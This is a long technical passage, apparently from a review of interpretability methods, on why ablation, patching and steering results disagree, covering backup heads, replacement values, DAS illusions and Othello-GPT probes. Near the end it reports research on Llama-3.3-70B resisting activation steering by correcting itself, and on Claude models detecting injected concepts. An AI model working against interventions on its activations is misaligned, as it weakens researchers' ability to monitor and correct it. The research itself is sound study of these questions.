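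Wang, Variengien and colleagues found backups of this kind in the language model GPT-2 small (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). They gave the model sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it completes with "Mary". Three attention heads, which they named "name movers", did most of the copying of the correct name to the output. When they ablated all three, the model's preference for the correct name over the other one fell by only about 5%. They then searched the ablated model for heads that affected the output directly and found eight "backup name movers", which did little of the copying in the intact model.

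GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and Wang and colleagues suggested that this had taught the model to keep backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

They used 1,209 prompts that asked for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer (the score from which the model computes that answer's probability). The total effect is how much this logit falls when the layer is ablated, by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and later layers have responded to the change. They expected the total effect to be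 at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation should also disrupt any later layers that relied on the missing output. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute substantially more to the logit.

Backup attention heads provided only part of the compensation. Late MLPs in this model often lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the answer was missing. When the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from these MLPs. When they ablated middle layers, the backup heads and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit, leaving about 30% of the effect to measure. With the same noise, detecting this smaller effect takes about 11 times as many prompts as detecting the full one.

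McGrath and colleagues also say that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, which would make null results common for the components where they are most misleading. Their data only partly support this claim. In the middle layers, compensation was roughly proportional to the direct effect, so ablating a layer with a larger direct effect triggered more compensation but also left a larger uncompensated effect.

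Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They found that self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Some of the repair came from the final normalisation step rather than from a backup. This step divides the residual stream by its size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head's output can shrink the residual stream, so that this step scales up what remains. They found that this could restore up to about 30% of a head's direct effect. Some of the rest came from small groups of neurons that suppressed the answer less after the ablation.

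Those three studies are from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now old. Khemais cites more recent work by Gong and colleagues (2026), who found in nine models that ablation activated dormant backups, which then distorted estimates of each component's importance.

Researchers can get around compensation by measuring something closer to the ablated component than the final output. They can measure the component's direct effect by holding every other component at its value from the intact run, but this misses any effect that passes through later components. Mueller instead measured an intermediate variable. In the small model Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues had found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but no earlier features leading to it, because their method kept only features that affected the model's output. Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the target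 and found a chain of earlier features that first detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. Such a result shows that an ablation affected the next step of a mechanism, but not that the behaviour depends on that step.

Geneticists have a similar problem. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) studied egfl7, a gene involved in forming blood vessels in zebrafish. Fish had severe defects when the researchers injected a molecule that blocked the gene's product, a method called knockdown. Fish with a mutation that disabled the gene mostly looked normal. The same injection did much less harm to these mutants, so most of the damage in the knockdown fish must have come from losing egfl7 rather than from a side effect of the injection. Related genes had become more active in the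 mutants, but not in the knockdown fish. A trained network can't adjust over time as a developing fish can, so any compensation has to come from connections it already has. But the example shows that the more thorough of two interventions can be the one that shows little effect.

### Ablations that matter only on some inputs

A network may need a mechanism on some inputs but not on others. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or by counting. They then tested the models on 1,000 strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each but aren't properly nested, to see which rule each model had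 learned.

In many of the models that followed the nesting rule, some attention heads tracked where a string broke it. To remove these patterns, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average on strings like those in the training data, but it had substantial effects on the new strings. There, models with one type of nesting head became less accurate, while models with another type became more accurate, apparently because those heads had been interfering with the rule. Across models, the effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues conclude that a negative ablation result is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

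They suggest that the models contain many redundant backup circuits, which compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. However, they did not identify any such circuits, and a simpler explanation is possible. Counting is enough to classify the familiar strings, and a head that attends equally to every token is well suited to counting because it averages over all of them. The ablated models may have got the right answers by counting, whatever rule they had followed before.

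On either explanation, the familiar strings were a poor test of the nesting mechanism because another method gave the same answers. The new strings were a better test because the two rules gave different answers for them. For a null result to count against a mechanism, the test likewise needs inputs on which the likely alternatives would produce different behaviour. If the original experiment used unusual prompts and the retest used ordinary ones, the change of prompts, rather than the change of intervention, may explain the null result.

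Li and colleagues also trained 79 language models to turn statements into questions. Models with a certain type of attention head usually followed the correct grammatical rule on new kinds of sentence, but ablating those heads left this behaviour essentially unchanged. Changing the inputs did not reveal an effect either. Other components may have taken over, or the heads may have appeared alongside the rule without helping to carry it out. The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations.

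### Adding a signal instead of removing one

*Many Are My Names* gives two reasons for steering features instead of ablating them. First, a dictionary may split a concept across several features. Second, a model can read the same information at several tokens, so if an ablation removes it at one token, the model may derive it again from another. The paper argues that steering avoids both problems because it adds a signal, which can produce the behaviour regardless of what the other features and tokens carry.

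The two-carrier example supports this argument only for prompts where the behaviour is absent. Adding 4 through either component changes the answer to "yes" if neither is active, but adding more changes nothing if both are already active. Mueller therefore recommends ablating components when they are active and injecting high activations when they are not. A component would then count as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or injecting it produces the behaviour.

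Steering produces many false positives. *Many Are My Names* required a feature to have a consistent effect on the text the model wrote. It applied the same test to 50 random directions in each of three layers, at strengths that matched the real features, and 36, 30 and 20 passed. Even if every real feature passed, passing would multiply the odds that a feature is real by only about 1.4, 1.7 and 2.5 in those layers.

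Testing for a particular effect is more informative than testing for any effect. Steering some of the real features made characters the model was playing behave like an AI assistant, and steering along 150 random directions never did. This shows only that those features are sufficient for the behaviour at the steering strength used. The added signal may also act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which the next section discusses.

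### Showing that a backup exists

Redundancy is an easy excuse for a null result, because a large network nearly always contains another component that might have taken over. To support this explanation, a researcher has to find that component and show that removing both has an effect that removing either alone does not. Removing more components also does more damage, so the researcher should also test the effect of removing the first component together with an unrelated one of similar size.

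Finding the other carrier can be hard because there are many combinations to test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a group one component at a time. This can work for preemption. Once Wang and colleagues had ablated the name movers, the backup heads became active and a second search could find them. Greedy search is less suitable for strict overdetermination, because removing any single component has no effect and so the search can't identify a first component. Injection could identify one, since each carrier changes the answer when injected into a prompt where neither is active.

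An explanation based on redundancy must also account for why the original intervention worked. If removing a direction at one layer changed the behaviour, the later layers evidently did not compensate for that loss. Compensation by later layers is therefore an unlikely reason for a null result from ablating features at the same layer and tokens. It is more likely that the features carried too little of the variable.

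Redundancy is a better explanation if the original intervention covered more of the network than the later one. Suppose two components write to the same direction, one at layer 10 and the other at layer 20. Projecting the direction out at every layer removes both contributions, along with anything that a backup writes to that direction later. Ablating features at layer 10 removes only the first contribution. The researcher can test this explanation by repeating the direction ablation at layer 10 alone. If that has no effect either, the two results differed because of where the researchers intervened, and the null result provides little evidence about the features. If the original finding came from patching or steering, redundancy can explain the mismatch without a difference in coverage, because a component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary.

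A search for a backup can also find nothing. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models predict whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" is more likely to continue with a thing. They measured how strongly each model preferred nouns for people over nouns for things, then ranked the connections between its components by their estimated effect on this preference. In each model, they selected the smallest set of top-ranked connections that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

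Ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than 6% of the difference in every model, while ablating other sets of 20 highly ranked connections left at least 58%. Punzo and colleagues then deleted the whole circuit they had found and searched the remaining connections for another. The best replacement restored less than 0.05% of the difference. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best replacement restored at most 5.6%. They take these results as further evidence that the original connections were necessary, but acknowledge that the results do not rule out a backup spread over many connections, or one that would appear only with different data or a different measure.

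But this search was unlikely to find a strong backup. Ablating 20 connections had already destroyed nearly all of the preference, and a working backup would have preserved it. The first MLP and its connection from the input were also among the most important parts of the circuit. Cutting a connection that early can deprive every later component, including any backups, of the information it needs. To find out whether the later layers contain redundant copies, researchers would have to cut later connections and leave the early ones in place.

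Searching for a backup would be more useful after an ablation that had no effect. Finding one would explain the null result, and finding none after a thorough search would make it more likely that the ablated component wasn't producing the behavior before the ablation.

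## When the original result is the artifact

A proxy intervention can also produce a null result because the proposed mechanism does not exist. The original intervention may have changed the behaviour by putting the network into a state it never reaches on its own. In that case, the null result is correct and the original finding is the one that needs explaining.

The original result is more plausibly an artifact if its test had a high false-positive rate, because a positive result from that test is only weak evidence for the mechanism.

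### A patch that creates its own pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a toy network to show how this can happen. The network has three hidden units, which take the values $(x, 0, x)$ for an input of $x$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network copies its input through the third unit alone. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is "dormant", meaning that it has the same value (zero) for every input.

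Patching along a direction is like ordinary activation patching, except that it changes only how far the activation extends along one vector $v$ of length one:

$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Suppose $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units. A researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The source activation is $(5, 0, 5)$ and the receiving activation is $(1, 0, 1)$. The patch adds 2 to each of the first two units, which gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the input had been 5.

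| What the researcher patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction combining the first two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching either of the first two units alone doesn't change the output. The first unit differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect the output, while the second affects the output but is the same for both inputs. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the first unit to move the second to a value it never has in a normal run.

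Direction ablation can go wrong in the same way. Removing $v$ from the activation $(5, 0, 5)$ leaves $(2.5, -2.5, 5)$, and the output falls from 5 to 0. A researcher who tried both interventions would conclude that $v$ is sufficient and necessary, although the unmodified network never uses the second unit.

Suppose instead that the third unit's value bypasses the layer, as information in a transformer can by staying in the residual stream. The layer then contains only $(x, 0)$. An SAE trained on its activations would learn a feature for the first unit but none for the second, which never varies. Ablating that feature would leave the output unchanged, while patching or ablating the direction would have the same effects as before. The finding would not replicate with learned features, and the null result would be correct because the layer contributes nothing to the output.

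### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, on Wang and colleagues' task, in which the model must choose Mary over the repeated name, John. The model represents whether the repeated name came first or second. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream, and later heads read it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP.

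Makelov and colleagues looked for the name order in that MLP anyway, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, changes the model's answers in a chosen way. They also ran DAS on the residual stream after layer 8. They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name, in logits, each patch removed. A value above 100% means the patched model preferred the wrong name on average.

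| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The "unread part" of a direction is the part that can't affect later computation. The MLP's 3,072 hidden values pass through a matrix with only 768 outputs, so activations can vary along at least 2,304 dimensions without changing the MLP's output. If a direction carries a variable that the model uses, removing its unread part should make little difference to its effect. This was true of the residual-stream direction, but the MLP direction lost most of its effect.

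Patching along the MLP direction also had a larger effect than patching the entire MLP activation. This would be strange if the MLP carried the name order, but the toy network explains it. Patching in an entire activation from a real prompt keeps any dormant part at its usual value, whereas patching along one direction can change it.

Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. They argue that directions in the residual stream itself are less prone to the problem. This is some reassurance about the earlier sections' direction ablations, most of which acted on the residual stream.

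### What the reply disputes

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, argue that removing the unread part can make a good direction look bad. In the toy network, the third unit carries the signal, so its direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. But the output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$, and part of that direction is at right angles to this combination. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When they patch with this vector, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the correct direction as an illusion.

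However, this result depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula assumes a length of one, but the remaining vector has a length of about 0.45. If it is rescaled to length one, the output is 5 and the third unit passes the test. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale the vector. They say that rescaling makes the apparent illusion worse, but in this example it removes the illusion.

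| Direction | Output after patching the whole direction | Readable part only | Readable part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| First two units combined | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Rescaling doesn't fix the test in this network, though, because the misleading direction then passes too. The output depends on a single combination of the units, so the readable parts of all directions that can affect it differ only in length. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones here, but not for the reason they give. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so the readable parts of two directions can differ in more than length, and the test gave very different results for the two directions found there.

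Their other objection is that the MLP direction barely worked. It flipped 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a patch can remove half of a model's preference without changing its answer, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal. If one component consistently shifts the log-odds by half, three of them would change the answer. That measure seems better for deciding whether the patch did anything, as log-odds were for ablation.

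The two groups agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, patching flipped the answer as intended about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. Neither group thinks the direction found there shows that the MLP carries this information in normal operation.

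The two groups still disagree about how to describe an effect that depends on a dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues consider it a fact about the network's latent structure, which interpretability methods ought to discover. Makelov and colleagues admit that the labels in their toy network are artificial, since rotating the axes of the hidden layer can make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. But they say that a similar relabelling in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They also doubt another possible description, that the MLP contains two representations of the name order that normally cancel out, because they find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain such pairs.

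The distinction may not matter for a claim about how a network can be controlled, but it does matter for a claim about how the unmodified network produces a behaviour, because a pathway that is inactive during the behaviour can't explain it. Lamsiyah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey, and add that a feature can remain useful for control even when its mechanistic interpretation fails.

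### Searches that can fit any network

DAS trains a direction to change the model's output, which is easier when it has fewer examples to fit. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts in GPT-2 XL, so that patching replaced the answer to one prompt with the answer to the other. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may work only for the pair used to train it. Even if it works perfectly, it supports only the uninteresting hypothesis that the model "returns the answer", which is true of any model that answers. They recommend training a direction on many examples and testing it on others.

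More flexible searches have a more serious problem. An alignment map translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. To test the algorithm, a researcher translates the activations from two runs into these variables, swaps one variable between the runs and translates the result back into an activation. The researcher then checks whether the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. DAS restricts the map to a rotation of the activation space.

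If the map can be any function, the test can succeed for any algorithm, whether or not the network computes anything like it. Suppose that every input produces a different activation, and that for every answer, some activation makes the network give it. The map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation and computes the algorithm's variables directly from that input. After the swap, it selects an activation that produces the required answer, so the test succeeds.

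In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, any neural network can be aligned with any algorithm if the alignment map is unrestricted. They also fitted such maps successfully to randomly initialised language models that could not perform the task. A successful alignment is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism unless the map is restricted enough to fail on a network without it. One way to check this is to run the same search on a randomly initialised network.

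A single direction is much less flexible, but how much researchers should trust it still depends on how they found it. One common method takes the difference between the average activations on two groups of prompts. This difference can't include a dormant component, which has the same average in both groups. A direction trained to change the output can include one, because adding a dormant component can change the output. A null result with learned features is therefore more likely to be correct when it contradicts a direction found by DAS in an MLP than when it contradicts a difference of averages in the residual stream.

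### Damage from the replacement value

Ablation must replace what it removes, and the replacement can have its own effects. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the loss of the original activation's information "deletion" and the effect of the information inserted in its place "spoofing". Spoofing can make the network process one prompt as if it were another. It can also combine information that never occurs together, and the network was never trained to produce sensible later activations from such combinations.

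Suppose an attention head writes 9 to a variable on some prompts and 11 on others. Zero ablation changes the variable by 9 or 11, although it normally varies by only 2. The behaviour might then collapse even if later layers don't use the difference between 9 and 11. Replacing the output with its average of 10 removes the same information but changes the variable by only 1.

In a 2026 forum post, a researcher described training an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and finding a feature that fired when a word or phrase appeared for the second time. To find out which attention head drove this feature, they ablated the heads in that layer one by one. Setting one head's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing it with the head's average output over the same prompts raised the activation by 7%. The researcher had already drafted an account of a circuit in which this head drove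 the feature, and abandoned it after seeing the second result. The post covers only one model and one layer, and the researcher warns against relying on the effect sizes.

The researcher attributes the disagreement to zero being a value that the model never encountered in training. That may be right, but the average came from prompts that all contained a repetition. If the head signals repetition about equally strongly on each of them, the average contains that signal too, and mean ablation would leave in place what the researcher wanted to remove. Taking the average over prompts without repetitions would help to separate the two explanations. If the feature's activation then fell sharply, the head probably does signal repetition. If it didn't, the original 57% would look more like an artifact of zero.

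### Choosing the least harmful constant

Li and Janson try to isolate deletion by replacing a component's activation with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; A = a),\, M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on input $x$, and $M(x; A = a)$ is its prediction with component $A$ fixed at the constant $a$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two predictions. Gradient descent starts with $a$ at the component's average activation and adjusts it to reduce the loss.

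No ablation that removes all information about the prompt can do less harm than ablating with the best constant, the one that minimizes loss. Zero and mean ablation also use a constant, so their loss can't be lower. Resample ablation uses a random value that doesn't depend on the current prompt, so its expected loss is an average over constants, which can't be below the minimum either. Any extra harm from these methods must come from spoofing, since they remove no more information about the prompt than the best constant does.

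Li and Janson tested this on attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 33.0% as much loss as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By this account, nearly nine tenths of the effect of zero ablation on the median component came from using zero as the replacement value.

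Resample ablation uses activations from real prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend, so its result is perhaps surprising. But an activation from a randomly chosen prompt contains specific information about the wrong names, which can distort the computation in later layers more than an average does. Li and Janson also compared each method with an ablation that took activations from the same sentence with different names. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was the most similar to that ablation's (a rank correlation of 0.91), and zero ablation's was the least similar (0.59).

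An effect that survives optimal ablation is good evidence that the network needs some information from the component, provided gradient descent has found a nearly optimal constant. A null result is harder to interpret. If a model refuses every prompt in the test, for example, the best constant for a component that signals refusal would also signal refusal. The model would go on refusing, and the component would appear unimportant. Optimal ablation measures only the information that distinguishes the prompts in the test, so the test has to include prompts with different values of the variable being studied. Even then, the best constant may convey some information, so the method reduces spoofing but doesn't always eliminate it.

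### Results that held under another ablation

Some conclusions hold across ablation methods, even though the methods can disagree widely. Two studies from 2026 repeated their main experiments with different replacement values and found the same main patterns.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the parts of five small language models that mattered most for each of six tasks, such as addition and science questions, then ablated these circuits by setting them to zero. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. When they consisted of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. They concluded that neuron circuits are specific to their tasks but circuits of larger components are not.

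With mean ablation, the two differences were 1.6 and 36.1 points, which support the same conclusion. The accuracy losses under the two methods also correlated at 0.97 for the larger components and 0.86 for neurons. The agreement was weaker when Li and Subramani selected the neurons with another method. For two Llama models, the damage beyond that from ablating a random set of the same size then fell from nearly half of the original accuracy to 39% and 36%.

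In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested whether different kinds of reasoning depend on different neurons. For each of 46 tasks, they took the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect and replaced their activations with those from a version of the problem that had a different answer. This reduced accuracy on other tasks in the same domain much more than on tasks in other domains. They repeated the experiment with mean and zero ablation on one of their six models, Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain.

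| Domain | Values from the altered problem | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Under mean and zero ablation, removing a domain's neurons reduced accuracy in other domains by at most 0.7 points, so the pattern held in all four domains. But the effects were much smaller, and under zero ablation language appeared to depend on its neurons more than formal reasoning did, reversing the original order. Han and colleagues explain that values from the altered problem push the model towards the wrong answer.

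A retest can therefore give a null result just because it uses a more neutral replacement. Someone who used mean ablation to retest the finding on physical reasoning would be looking for an effect about an eighth as large. With the same noise, they would need nearly 70 times as many problems to detect it as reliably.

Both studies compared the effects of ablating different sets of neurons or components, so general damage from a bad replacement value would have appeared on both sides of the comparison and partly cancelled out. The forum report relied on the effect of one head on one feature, so such damage could not cancel out in the same way. The reruns are therefore more reassuring about comparisons between ablations than about claims that a particular component causes a particular effect.

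### A success that was a different effect

If ablating or steering a single feature does nothing, a natural next step is to try many. Vicentino did this in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026) and got a strong effect, but it turned out not to be the intended one.

Vicentino searched Qwen3.6-27B for features that distinguish entities the model knows about from those it doesn't. The best feature scored a fairly good 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Vicentino wanted to use such features for calibration, so that the model would answer when it had the knowledge and decline when it didn't. Steering the single feature had no effect on calibration, but ablating 200 features changed it by four to eight standard deviations relative to ablating random sets of the same size.

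But a language model that graded the answers for correctness found that the ablated model invented more. On entities the model supposedly knew, incorrect answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct answers fell from 8% to 0%, so the remaining responses must have fallen from 30% to 23%. If most of these were refusals, anyone counting only refusals would have seen the model refuse less often on familiar entities, which looks like better calibration.

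Ablating random sets of 200 features did not have the same effect, but this comparison did not establish that the effect was an improvement in calibration. The apparent success with many features was an artifact of the measure, and the null result from the single feature was better evidence of whether these features could improve calibration.

### Observations that point to an artifact

When a retest disagrees with an original finding, the finding is more likely to be an artifact if the original effect depends heavily on the replacement value. A researcher can check this by repeating the original ablation with zero, averages from several kinds of prompt, values from matched prompts and the optimal constant. If only zero has an effect, the claim that later layers use information from the component is doubtful. But this comparison is informative only if some of the averages come from prompts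 where the variable is absent or has a different value. Otherwise, mean ablation may preserve the variable, as it could have in the forum report.

Another sign is that random directions have similar effects. If removing any direction of comparable importance to the activation changes the behaviour equally often, the original result shows that the network is fragile, not that it uses the named variable. Vicentino mentions earlier work on ablating larger numbers of features, in which the apparent signal disappeared because random sets had similar effects. A larger effect than that of random directions is weaker evidence that the network does use the variable, as both Vicentino's experiment and Li and Subramani's show. In Li and Subramani's experiment, the larger components mattered more than random ones on most tasks, but ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage. Comparing with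 components that matter for something else is therefore a stricter test than comparing with random ones.

The third observation is that activations don't naturally vary along the part of the direction that later layers read. Measuring variation along the whole direction can miss this. In the toy network, activations vary along the misleading direction, but only because of the first unit, which nothing reads. Makelov and colleagues therefore split a direction into the part that later layers read and the part they don't, and compare how much real activations vary along each.

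Wu and colleagues caution that patterns in activations can't establish causes, since a neuron can track a concept closely without affecting the output. That is a good objection, but it has less force when a researcher infers from a lack of variation that a mechanism is absent. If the readable part has the same value on two prompts, it can't be the reason the network answers them differently. It could still supply a constant the network needs on both, or vary on prompts the researcher didn't include.

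A researcher can also test this directly by repeating the original patch while holding the supposedly dormant part at its normal value. In the toy network, patching along the misleading direction gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of 5. Resetting the second unit to zero gives $(3, 0, 1)$, and the output returns to 1. After a patch to the third unit, the same reset has no effect because that patch did not change the second unit.

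## Findings that were tested with a second method

A disagreement between two interventions is easiest to interpret when nothing else changed. Tiwari and colleagues came close with the truth direction by applying both interventions to the same model and statements. In most of the cases below, the second test also changed the labels, the model, the task or the measure, and that often explains more of the disagreement than the change of intervention does.

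### A board that looked nonlinear

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players capture their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. The model, Othello-GPT, was given only lists of moves, but it predicted a legal next move 99.99% of the time. To test whether it tracked the board, the researchers trained probes to read each square from its activations as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. The same kind of probe got 27% to 29% wrong on an untrained network, so training had made little difference to the linear probe's accuracy. A nonlinear probe got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained model.

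The researchers then used the nonlinear probe to edit the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for one square changed. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. So the model used the board state, but apparently did not represent it linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same model with different labels, marking each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the current player, who changes with every move. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

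To see why the labels matter so much, let $u$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be +1 when the current player is Black and −1 when it is White. The disc's colour is then the product

$$c = s \cdot u$$

with +1 for black and −1 for white. If the activations hold $s$ and $u$ along two separate directions, a linear probe can read either one but can't multiply them. Black discs occupy two opposite corners of the square formed by the values of $s$ and $u$, and white discs occupy the other two, so no straight line separates them. A nonlinear probe can compute the product itself.

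The accuracies of the linear probes are consistent with this explanation. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that identified the empty squares but guessed the colour of every disc would be right about $53 + 47/2 \approx 76\%$ of the time. The best linear probes for colour achieved 75% in one study and just under 80% in the other.

Nanda and colleagues also intervened, by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at every layer. They counted how many of the model's predicted moves were wrong for the edited board across 1,000 test positions.

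| Edit | Errors without intervention | Gradient descent on the nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The claim that the model uses the board state therefore held under a second intervention. The linear probe's failure was evidence against a linear code for black and white, but not against a linear code for the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports that linear probes reach 99.5% accuracy with the newer labels. A researcher who searched for a learned feature that means "black disc on this square" could have repeated the mistake made with the first probes, and a null result from ablating the nearest match would have been weak evidence about whether the model tracks the board.

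Both interventions show that changing the model's board state is sufficient to change its moves. It is less clear whether the model always needs the board state to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that it has a simpler method for crowded boards. Steering still worked in end games, with 0.11 errors per position, but ablating the board directions there might have much less effect.

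### Two ways of pushing a model off topic

Resistance to steering is a simpler case, because the two methods gave consistent results. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain things like how to calculate a probability. As it answered, they added the decoder direction of an unrelated SAE feature at every token. The model usually drifted off topic, but in 3.8% of 4,877 responses it interrupted itself, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and gave a better answer while the steering continued. There were no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering.

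The SAE directions were somewhat suspect because the SAE came from layer 50, but the researchers steered at layer 33, which gave better results. The model might have been reacting to directions that mean little at that layer. The researchers repeated the experiment with contrastive vectors, which come from differences in activations (here on Wikipedia text) and need no SAE. With these vectors, the model corrected itself in 3.6% of responses. This rate is statistically indistinguishable from the original, which has a sampling error range of roughly 3.3% to 4.3% based on about 4,900 responses.

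The behaviour occurs with both kinds of direction, which is a more useful result than the close match between their rates. The rate depends heavily on the strength of the steering, which McKenzie and colleagues had calibrated separately for each feature. When they used the same strength for all features, the model successfully corrected itself in at most 1.0% of responses at any of the ten strengths they tried.

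The agreement also doesn't show that the model detects the steering itself. Both methods make it write off-topic text, and it may be noticing what it has written. When the researchers gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, so off-topic text alone can prompt a correction. The researchers found better evidence of resistance in what the model wrote after correcting itself. Under continued steering, text that followed a natural correction improved on a baseline by 2.1 times as much as text that followed an on-topic opening of the same length.

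The evidence for this mechanism comes from one kind of intervention. Researchers found 26 SAE features that distinguished on-topic from off-topic responses and set them to zero during steering. The share of responses with a successful correction fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating random features did not reduce restarts. The effect was larger on new prompts, with a reduction of 30% to 45%, but this was a direct replication, so it could share any artifact of the first ablation. The large sample also mattered, because with 500 responses in each condition, a standard z-test would have missed the original drop about six times in seven.

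### Two accounts of how models detect an injected concept

In other experiments, researchers ask the model whether someone has changed its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added a vector for a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. The models sometimes detected it and named the concept. Lindsey suggested that they might have a mechanism that responds to unusual activations, but did not trace one.

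In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues used transcoders to look for this mechanism and found two stages. Early "evidence carrier" features respond to the injection and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise produce the default answer that nothing is there.

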